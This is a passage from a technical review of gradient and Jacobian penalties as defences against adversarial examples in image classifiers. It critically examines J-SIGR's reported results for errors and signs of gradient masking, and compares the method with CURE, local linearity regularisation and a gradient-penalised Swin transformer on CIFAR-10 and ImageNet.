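| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 52.6% | 43.1% | 55.0% | 55.1% |

In the first row, J-SIGR has 57.6% accuracy under FGSM and 53.7% under PGD, but the headline comparison gives 57.6% as the PGD result. Both tables list 90.1% clean accuracy, so they probably describe the same network, and someone may have copied the FGSM figure into the wrong column. The journal version repeats the discrepancy. Even with the lower figure, J-SIGR has a reported advantage of 14.6 points for ResNet-20.

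The baselines come from *Parametric Noise Injection* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019), which tested a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise to a network's weights. Its results for undefended and PGD-trained networks of these six sizes match those in the J-SIGR table in 34 of 36 entries, and the other two differ by at most 0.2 points. Reusing published baselines is common, but the J-SIGR and baseline results therefore came from different training runs and perhaps from different networks. Liu and colleagues describe a ResNet-20 with 9 × 9 filters and 9, 18 and 36 channels. If that description is accurate, their network has about 760,000 weights, while the one He and colleagues used has 270,000 parameters.

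The headline table mixes results from different networks and attacks even more. Its 46.1% for PGD training matches He and colleagues' result for a ResNet-20 four times as wide as usual. Its 51.8% for JARN comes from combining JARN with FGSM training, on a much larger network and under ten-step PGD, whereas J-SIGR was tested with seven steps.

J-SIGR's accuracy also changes surprisingly little when the attack takes more steps. PGD lowers the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks by 7 to 10 points more than FGSM does. For J-SIGR, the difference is at most 3.9 points, and FGSM is very slightly stronger against the widest network. This could be a good sign, because one step works almost as well as seven when the loss is nearly linear. It could also mean that misleading gradients keep PGD from making much progress.

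Liu and colleagues tried to rule out misleading gradients by making PGD stronger. Accuracy levelled off at about 40 steps, which is reassuring on its own, since plain JARN kept losing accuracy with more steps. They also report that accuracy stopped falling once they raised the perturbation budget ε to 0.5. They take this as evidence against gradient obfuscation, reasoning that a stronger attack would otherwise have broken the defence.

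That reasoning is backwards. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network then has to give every image the same answer, and with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. The graph in the journal version covers budgets up to 0.9, but its vertical axis runs only from 45% to 60%. Either the attack missed perturbations that exist, or the graph uses a different scale for the budget, which neither version explains. Liu and colleagues present this result as a test that the method passed, but high accuracy at such large budgets is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

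He and colleagues had also reported that their defence passed every item on a checklist for obfuscated gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) includes that defence among its cases. Neither version of the J-SIGR paper reports results against AutoAttack, which had been available for two years when the preprint appeared.

### Did the training include adversarial examples?

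The steps of the J-SIGR algorithm include random noise but no attack. In the preprint, however, the caption of the table of network sizes describes a model trained "by our method with AT" (adversarial training), and the introduction mentions bringing the Jacobian norm into adversarial training. The journal version drops both phrases but keeps a column of results headed "JN+AT", for the Jacobian norm with adversarial training.

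If the networks were also trained on adversarial examples, the results show that penalties can add to the benefit of adversarial training, as earlier studies had suggested, and J-SIGR takes more computation than the method it is presented as improving on.

Earlier results make this reading plausible. J-SIGR's PGD results in the table range from 52.8% to 55.4%, and JARN came close only when Chan and colleagues combined it with FGSM training. Reaching these results without adversarial examples, on much smaller networks, would be a large advance, and no experiment isolates what produced the results.

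### Jacobian norms that rise with robustness

One table in both versions lists a Jacobian norm for each of 14 layers of a ResNet-20, so it should show the mechanism. After ordinary training, no layer has a norm above 0.004, and accuracy under PGD is 0%. With the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training, the largest norm is 0.782 and accuracy is 54%. With a layer-by-layer Jacobian penalty and the loss-gradient penalty, the largest norm is 0.580 and accuracy is 57%. The undefended network therefore has much smaller norms than the two networks trained with a penalty on them.

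Liu and colleagues say that ordinary training fails because the norms shrink to negligible values. That contradicts their theory, in which small norms are the goal. The norms of separate layers need not follow the norm of the whole network, but a layer-by-layer penalty should still lower each layer's norm.

The paper by He and colleagues has a very similar table with a similar explanation, but that table lists learned noise levels. The explanation makes sense there, because ordinary training tends to remove the noise, while adversarial training tends to preserve some of it. If the J-SIGR table also lists something other than Jacobian norms, there is no contradiction, but the table no longer supports the theory.

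### The transfer tests

Both versions cite the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training is ineffective against transferred examples, but those experiments concerned single-step training. The preprint also uses "transferred" too broadly, suggesting that the term covers an adversarial example with added Gaussian noise.

The first experiment by Liu and colleagues closely follows Ross and Doshi-Velez. It applies FGSM perturbations made on one network to others, and the penalised networks keep more accuracy than the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained network learned from FGSM perturbations with a budget of 0.3, so the comparison shows the known weakness of single-step training again. Liu and colleagues give no other training budget for CIFAR-10, where 0.3 would be almost ten times the usual 8/255. On MNIST, they also report that perturbations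 made on a distilled network fool the adversarially trained one. Ross and Doshi-Velez, however, had found that such perturbations fooled no other network and were usually zero, because the distilled network's gradients were too small for the computer to represent.

The second experiment is the only one that tests multi-step training directly. Liu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with PGD and another with J-SIGR, then attacked each with perturbations made on the other. Accuracy under these attacks was 78.14% for the J-SIGR network and 76.82% for the PGD-trained network.

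By this measure, multi-step adversarial training is hardly weaker than J-SIGR against transferred attacks. The 1.3-point gap could come entirely from a difference in clean accuracy, which neither version reports for these two networks. Both results are far above the white-box accuracies that the paper gives for smaller networks. When He and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 75% in both directions. The paper's own evidence therefore goes against the claim that motivates it.

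The test is also too easy to show that J-SIGR resists transferred attacks. Surveys of robust models found that attacks transfer best between models of the same type, but neither network faced perturbations from another network trained the same way. JARN's results are a second reason for caution, because it did almost as well as J-SIGR under perturbations from a PGD-trained network but failed almost completely under AutoAttack.

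The preprint also tests two black-box attacks that query the target. ZOO estimates gradients from the target's scores, and the substitute attack trains a surrogate on the target's outputs. On 200 test images, their success rates fall from about 80% and 77% against an adversarially trained network to 49.00% and 48.80% against J-SIGR. These differences are large even for so few images. But for one version of their noise defence, He and colleagues report almost the same drop under ZOO, from about 80% to 50.00%.

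The journal version prints the same numbers with different labels.

| Reported figure | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| 78.14 ± 0.26 | J-SIGR accuracy, CIFAR-10 | J-SIGR accuracy, ImageNet |
| 76.82 ± 0.19 | PGD-trained accuracy, CIFAR-10 | PGD-trained accuracy, ImageNet |
| 49.00 | ZOO success rate | MI-FGSM success rate |
| 48.80 | Substitute success rate | ABI-FGM success rate |

MI-FGSM and ABI-FGM are iterative attacks designed to transfer. Experiments on another dataset with other attacks would not reproduce all four averages and both standard deviations to the second decimal, so at least one set of labels must be wrong. The journal version also reports a 41.20% success rate for a third attack, but it does not explain the repetition. The figures labelled ImageNet therefore cannot be used as evidence that the method works on large images.

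### Gradients that look like images

Liu and colleagues also argue that J-SIGR makes networks easier to interpret. They repeat Ross and Doshi-Velez's study of how people judge digits altered by the JSMA attack. Participants chose the attacker's label for 20.2% of the images made using a network trained with the filtered loss-gradient penalty, compared with 16.4% for the unfiltered penalty. The results for the unfiltered penalty and for distillation are identical to those Ross and Doshi-Velez published, including how often people found the mistake reasonable. If Liu and colleagues reused these results, the two percentages come from separate studies, with different networks and probably different participants. With about 110 answers per network, the gap of 3.8 percentage points is roughly four answers.

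They also show that J-SIGR's Jacobians resemble the input images more than a PGD-trained network's do, and say this demonstrates improved robustness. But J-SIGR trains its Jacobians to look that way, as JARN does, and JARN's failure shows that a network can learn image-like gradients without becoming robust.

### What a single study of this kind can establish

One well-tested network would be enough to show that a derivative penalty can match multi-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, even though the proof is wrong and the images are small. The J-SIGR experiments could have supplied such a network, but the uncertainty about adversarial examples and the signs of masking leave the question open. The journal version links to code, so others could run AutoAttack on the method, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

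Showing that the Jacobian norm is the cause would take more evidence. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the Jacobian penalty only on MNIST and only under FGSM, and they did not train CIFAR-10 networks with each part of the method removed in turn. A convincing test would run those CIFAR-10 ablations with one architecture and one training schedule, and would measure margins as well as norms to check whether the ratio between them improves.

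A study of one new method cannot show that adversarial training in general fails against transferred attacks. That would take many adversarially trained targets and several kinds of surrogate. The surveys include both, and their results do not support the claim for multi-step training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues studied the narrower question of how much robustness a penalty on natural images can provide on ImageNet without adversarial examples.

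## Gradient penalties on ImageNet, activation functions and curvature

Finlay and Oberman asked the same question in 2019 and got much weaker results. They trained a ResNet-50 with ReLU activations on ImageNet, penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient. They then attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including PGD and one that needs no gradients, and kept the most successful attack for each image. The table gives the share of images for which the correct class stayed among the network's top five guesses, a more lenient test than the usual one.

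| Penalty weight | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 29.4% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 89.7% | 47.2% | 4.1% |

The penalty helped at 2/255 but gave almost no benefit at 8/255. This may be partly because an ℓ2 penalty does not match an ℓ∞ attack, whose linear effect depends on the gradient's ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman used an ℓ1 penalty instead, which gave 41.3% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 54.0% for adversarial training.

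They also estimated ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its linear prediction, by sampling points around the images. For one penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimate at an ℓ2 distance of 1 was 0.05, compared with 3.13 for the undefended network and 0.06 for an adversarially trained one. These estimates are not reliable enough to certify a network. For the ℓ1-penalised network at 8/255, they gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the error rate, but the attacks raised it to 58.7%.

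### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature and left the slope alone. Their method, CURE, adds this term to the training loss:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector in the FGSM direction and h is a fixed distance. The term is large when the gradient changes between the two points. Measuring the curvature in every direction would take one backward pass per direction. But on CIFAR-10 only a few of the 3,072 directions have much curvature, and the FGSM direction tends to be close to one of them.

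They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 epochs. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training, and a larger WideResNet kept 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. Using 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD, so neither test showed signs of gradient masking.

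Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a main cause of the robustness that adversarial training provides, not a by-product. The experiment supports this fairly well, since CURE gets most of the benefit without minimising the loss on perturbed images. They suggest the rest could come from higher-order effects or better settings. They did not test CURE on ImageNet.

### Local linearity regularisation

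CURE compares gradients at two points, so the loss could still bend elsewhere within the budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, look for the point where the linear approximation is worst:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

This quantity, the local linearity measure, is zero if the loss is exactly linear throughout the budget. Adding and subtracting the linear prediction gives a bound on the effect of any perturbation δ within the budget:

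| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇ₓL(x) | + γ(ε, x)

The first term on the right is the change predicted from the slope, and the second is the largest possible error in that prediction. The bound involves no approximation, but it requires the true maximum γ, which an attacker or a training algorithm can only estimate.

Measurements of γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 fit the earlier account of catastrophic overfitting. With one or two PGD steps per update, γ was around 10, and the trained networks had 0% robust accuracy. With four, eight or sixteen steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

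Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises γ and the predicted change |δ · ∇ₓL| at the perturbation δ where the linear approximation is worst. Finding δ takes a few gradient steps, so LLR still searches around each training image, as adversarial training does.

Penalising γ alone turns out to work too, which is surprising, because a steep straight line also has γ = 0. The explanation is that cross-entropy is itself curved. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one has probability p, and a perturbation lowers the margin by s, with the logits changing linearly. The slope predicts that the loss will rise by (1 − p)s, and the curvature of cross-entropy adds about ½p(1 − p)s². A steep margin therefore raises γ, and to this approximation

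(predicted rise)² ≤ (2/p) · γ

so a small γ also limits the slope. The argument fails if the network's own curvature cancels that of the cross-entropy. In practice, a CIFAR-10 network trained with only the γ penalty and two search steps kept 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack that Qin and colleagues used. GradAlign had little effect without FGSM training, and the same example suggests why. With two classes and linear logits, the gradient's direction never changes, so GradAlign's penalty is zero however steep the margin is.

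The next table compares several methods on a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The stronger attack targets each wrong class in turn, while the weaker one targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training method | Clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
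| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training is ahead under the weaker attack and LLR under the stronger one. All four networks use softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU. The originally published CURE network had only 37.57% accuracy under the stronger attack. Qin and colleagues credit the improvement in their versions of earlier methods largely to the learning-rate schedule, so these figures do not isolate the effect of softplus.

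On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR had 47.00% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.70% after adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher (72.7% against 69.2%), and its training was about five times faster because it used 2 search steps per update instead of 30. Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 images and used the weaker attack, because trying a thousand classes in turn would have taken days. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered accuracy more for adversarial training than for LLR, so LLR's lead on ImageNet may well be real, but both accuracies under attack are probably too high.

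The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where LLR kept 6.1% accuracy and adversarial training kept 6.3%. LLR's clean accuracy also fell to 51.2%. The perturbed images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes, and Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for a sensible test of robustness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues later made a related objection to transfer tests at 16/255.

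### A Swin transformer trained without adversarial examples

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simpler idea of penalising only the slope, and only at unperturbed images. They started from a pretrained Swin transformer and trained it for 100 epochs on the loss

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the preprocessed pixel values. The penalty, apart from its weight, is therefore the rise in loss that FGSM would cause if the loss were linear. With both weights equal to 1, the whole expression would be the first-order estimate of the loss under attack.

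The comparison network started from the same pretrained model and used three-step adversarial training at 4/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The gap between the two methods was 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. It might be larger at the two smaller budgets if the adversarially trained network had been trained specifically for them. Under 100-step PGD, the gap keeps widening at larger budgets but stays below 10 points up to 32/255, where both networks have lost most of their accuracy.

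Unlike the results for JARN and J-SIGR, these figures come with good evidence against gradient masking. Doubling the steps in the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack fooled the network on only 0.02% more images, and adding two more attacks fooled it on another 0.08%. Accuracy also falls smoothly to zero as the budget grows.

The method also works on small images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with the penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was about eight points higher. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list J-SIGR among the earlier methods that had not shown competitive results on ImageNet.

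### Why the penalty fails with ReLU

Earlier researchers had not noticed that a plain gradient penalty could work this well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think the main difference is the activation function. Swin transformers use GeLU, which resembles ReLU but bends gradually, while most earlier experiments used ReLU.

To test this, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, another smooth function. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned the networks for three epochs, along with an unmodified ReLU network to keep the comparison fair. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the penalty or adversarial training.

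| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. The penalised ReLU network's clean accuracy was 16.94%, which shows that it failed to learn the task rather than just ending up less robust.

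The difficulty appears in a single hidden unit z = φ(x + c), where c is a bias. Its derivative with respect to the input is φ′(x + c). If x + c = 0.1, the derivative with ReLU is 1. Lowering c by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the derivative to 0, which is what the penalty is supposed to encourage. But a tiny change in c leaves the derivative at 1, so the penalty's gradient with respect to c is zero and gives training no signal to lower c. With softplus, the derivative at 0.1 is about 0.52 and falls steadily as c falls, so training can reduce it by lowering c.

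In a full ReLU network, the penalty can still shrink the weights that set the slope of the current linear piece. But the computed update does not account for the possibility that it will move an image into another piece, where the slope may be quite different, so it may fail to reduce the penalty. Even when the penalty does reduce the slope at an image, the next piece may be much steeper, as Finlay and Oberman had pointed out.

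Adversarial training avoids the first problem because it needs only the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, computed at a perturbed image. The activation function can still affect adversarial training in other ways. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images falls as training continues.

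The experiment does not show that every gradient penalty fails with ReLU. All the penalised ResNets used the same penalty weight, and a lower one might have let the ReLU network learn. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network trained without trouble, but their penalty was probably milder, and their finite-difference method also discourages some curvature. Unsuitable optimiser settings made training crash even with smooth activations, and may explain some of the earlier disappointing results.

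### Slope and curvature away from the image

The Swin transformer trained with a gradient penalty also has low curvature, so the penalty's success may not contradict the view that curvature matters more than slope. On ImageNet validation images, the largest curvature of the loss averaged about a million for the ordinary network, 0.79 for the penalised one and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one. The average ℓ2 length of the loss gradient was 28.7 for the ordinary network and 0.31 for both of the others.

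Some of this reduction follows mathematically from shrinking the logits' derivatives, because part of the loss's curvature comes from cross-entropy and grows with the square of those derivatives. Smaller derivatives don't guarantee lower curvature overall, because the network's own curvature also contributes.

The two robust networks are almost indistinguishable when measured at the clean images, although one is 4.5 points more robust than the other. They differ only further from these images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the straight line from each clean image to an image perturbed by five-step PGD. Gradients grew along this line in both networks, but they grew faster in the penalised one, and its curvature rose well above that of the adversarially trained network. In a separate test at random points within the perturbation budget, the penalised network's average departure from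 linearity was about twice that of the adversarially trained network.

This would explain why the gap in robust accuracy widens with the budget, since the penalty controls the slope at the image and its effect weakens with distance. It also means that neither the gradient norm nor the curvature at the clean image is a valid way to rank these two networks by robustness.

### Aligning gradients with edges

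In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to align the gradient of one logit, usually that of a likely class, with an edge map of the image, without penalising the gradient's size. They computed the edge map by squaring the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at each pixel and adding them. They measured alignment with cosine similarity, which depends on direction but not length.

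The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. This robust accuracy is 62% of what adversarial training achieves, and the network reached it without adversarial examples or a norm penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues see this as significant evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness.

Their failed attempts suggest a more limited conclusion, that the smoothness of the gradient may matter more than its resemblance to the image. In one attempt, they aligned the absolute values of the gradient with the edge map. The absolute values came to look like edges, but the gradient itself flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust. An edge map has no negative values, so a signed gradient that matches it cannot flip in this way.

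How closely a network's gradients resemble image edges is also a poor measure of its robustness. The correlation across pixels between log gradient size and log edge strength was 0.61 for the edge-trained network and 0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained networks, which were much more robust. Robust networks also don't necessarily categorise images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed. On these images, 17 other robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

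### Current ImageNet standings

In July 2026, the ImageNet leaderboard of RobustBench had 30 models, none newer than 2024, according to *VanillaBench*. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 46.69%. The best model, a large Swin transformer with MeanSparse, reached 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on clean images. MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small variations in its internal features. The 62.12% may be somewhat too high, because an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%.

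The penalised Swin transformer's 51.58% is above the leaderboard's average and about ten points below its top. Much of that gap is due to network size, since the top model uses a larger Swin. Reznik and colleagues list a RobustBench model from the 2024 study at 53.1% on a sample of 1,000 images, compared with 62.3% for a large adversarially trained Swin. It is unclear from the smaller model's name whether it is the penalised or the adversarially trained one.

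*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports record robust accuracy on ImageNet from adversarial training with very large networks and web-scale data, so the leaderboard's top entry may not be the best result in the literature.

### The full Jacobian and transferred attacks

The 2024 study is the best evidence that a derivative penalty can work on large images, but its penalty is on the loss gradient, not the Jacobian norm. A confident network can have a small loss gradient and a large Jacobian norm. The AutoAttack results show that the penalty did more than raise confidence. Many gradients were also small on clean images that the penalised network misclassified, which confidence in the correct class cannot explain. A penalty on all thousand rows of the Jacobian would restrict the network more, but these experiments do not show whether that would give more robustness or merely lower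 clean accuracy.

The loss gradient also needs careful interpretation as a measure of robustness, because it tends to be large when the network misclassifies an image. In a publicly available adversarially trained Swin transformer, the gradient's average ℓ1 norm was 11 on images the network still classified correctly after ten-step PGD and 76 on the rest. But the network had already misclassified more than half of those remaining images before the attack.

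AutoAttack does not establish robustness to transferred attacks either, because all four of its attacks compute their perturbations on the model under test, without a surrogate. It can miss adversarial examples that a transferred attack finds, as it did for one defence on RobustBench.

In their one transfer test, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100-step PGD to compute perturbations on their adversarially trained Swin transformer and applied them to the penalised one, which kept 63.59% accuracy. The same attack computed on the penalised network itself (a white-box attack) left 54%. The transferred attack did about 60% as much damage as the white-box attack (a loss of 14 points, against 24). Wang, Zheng and colleagues had found normalised rates of only 10% to 32% between robust classifiers with different architectures. The two Swin transformers have the same architecture and started from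 the same pretrained weights, which probably explains much of the difference. Even so, the two networks shared weaknesses although one was trained with a penalty and the other on adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports the same ordering on small images. Perturbations computed on an independently trained network or an undefended one did considerably less damage to its regularised network than perturbations computed on the regularised network itself.

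A harder test would use a second penalised network as the surrogate, because attacks tend to transfer best between networks trained in the same way. An attacker who knew that the target had a gradient penalty could train such a surrogate on ImageNet and replace plain PGD with an attack designed to transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests do not cover this case, because all the robust vision-language encoders in them were adversarially fine-tuned.
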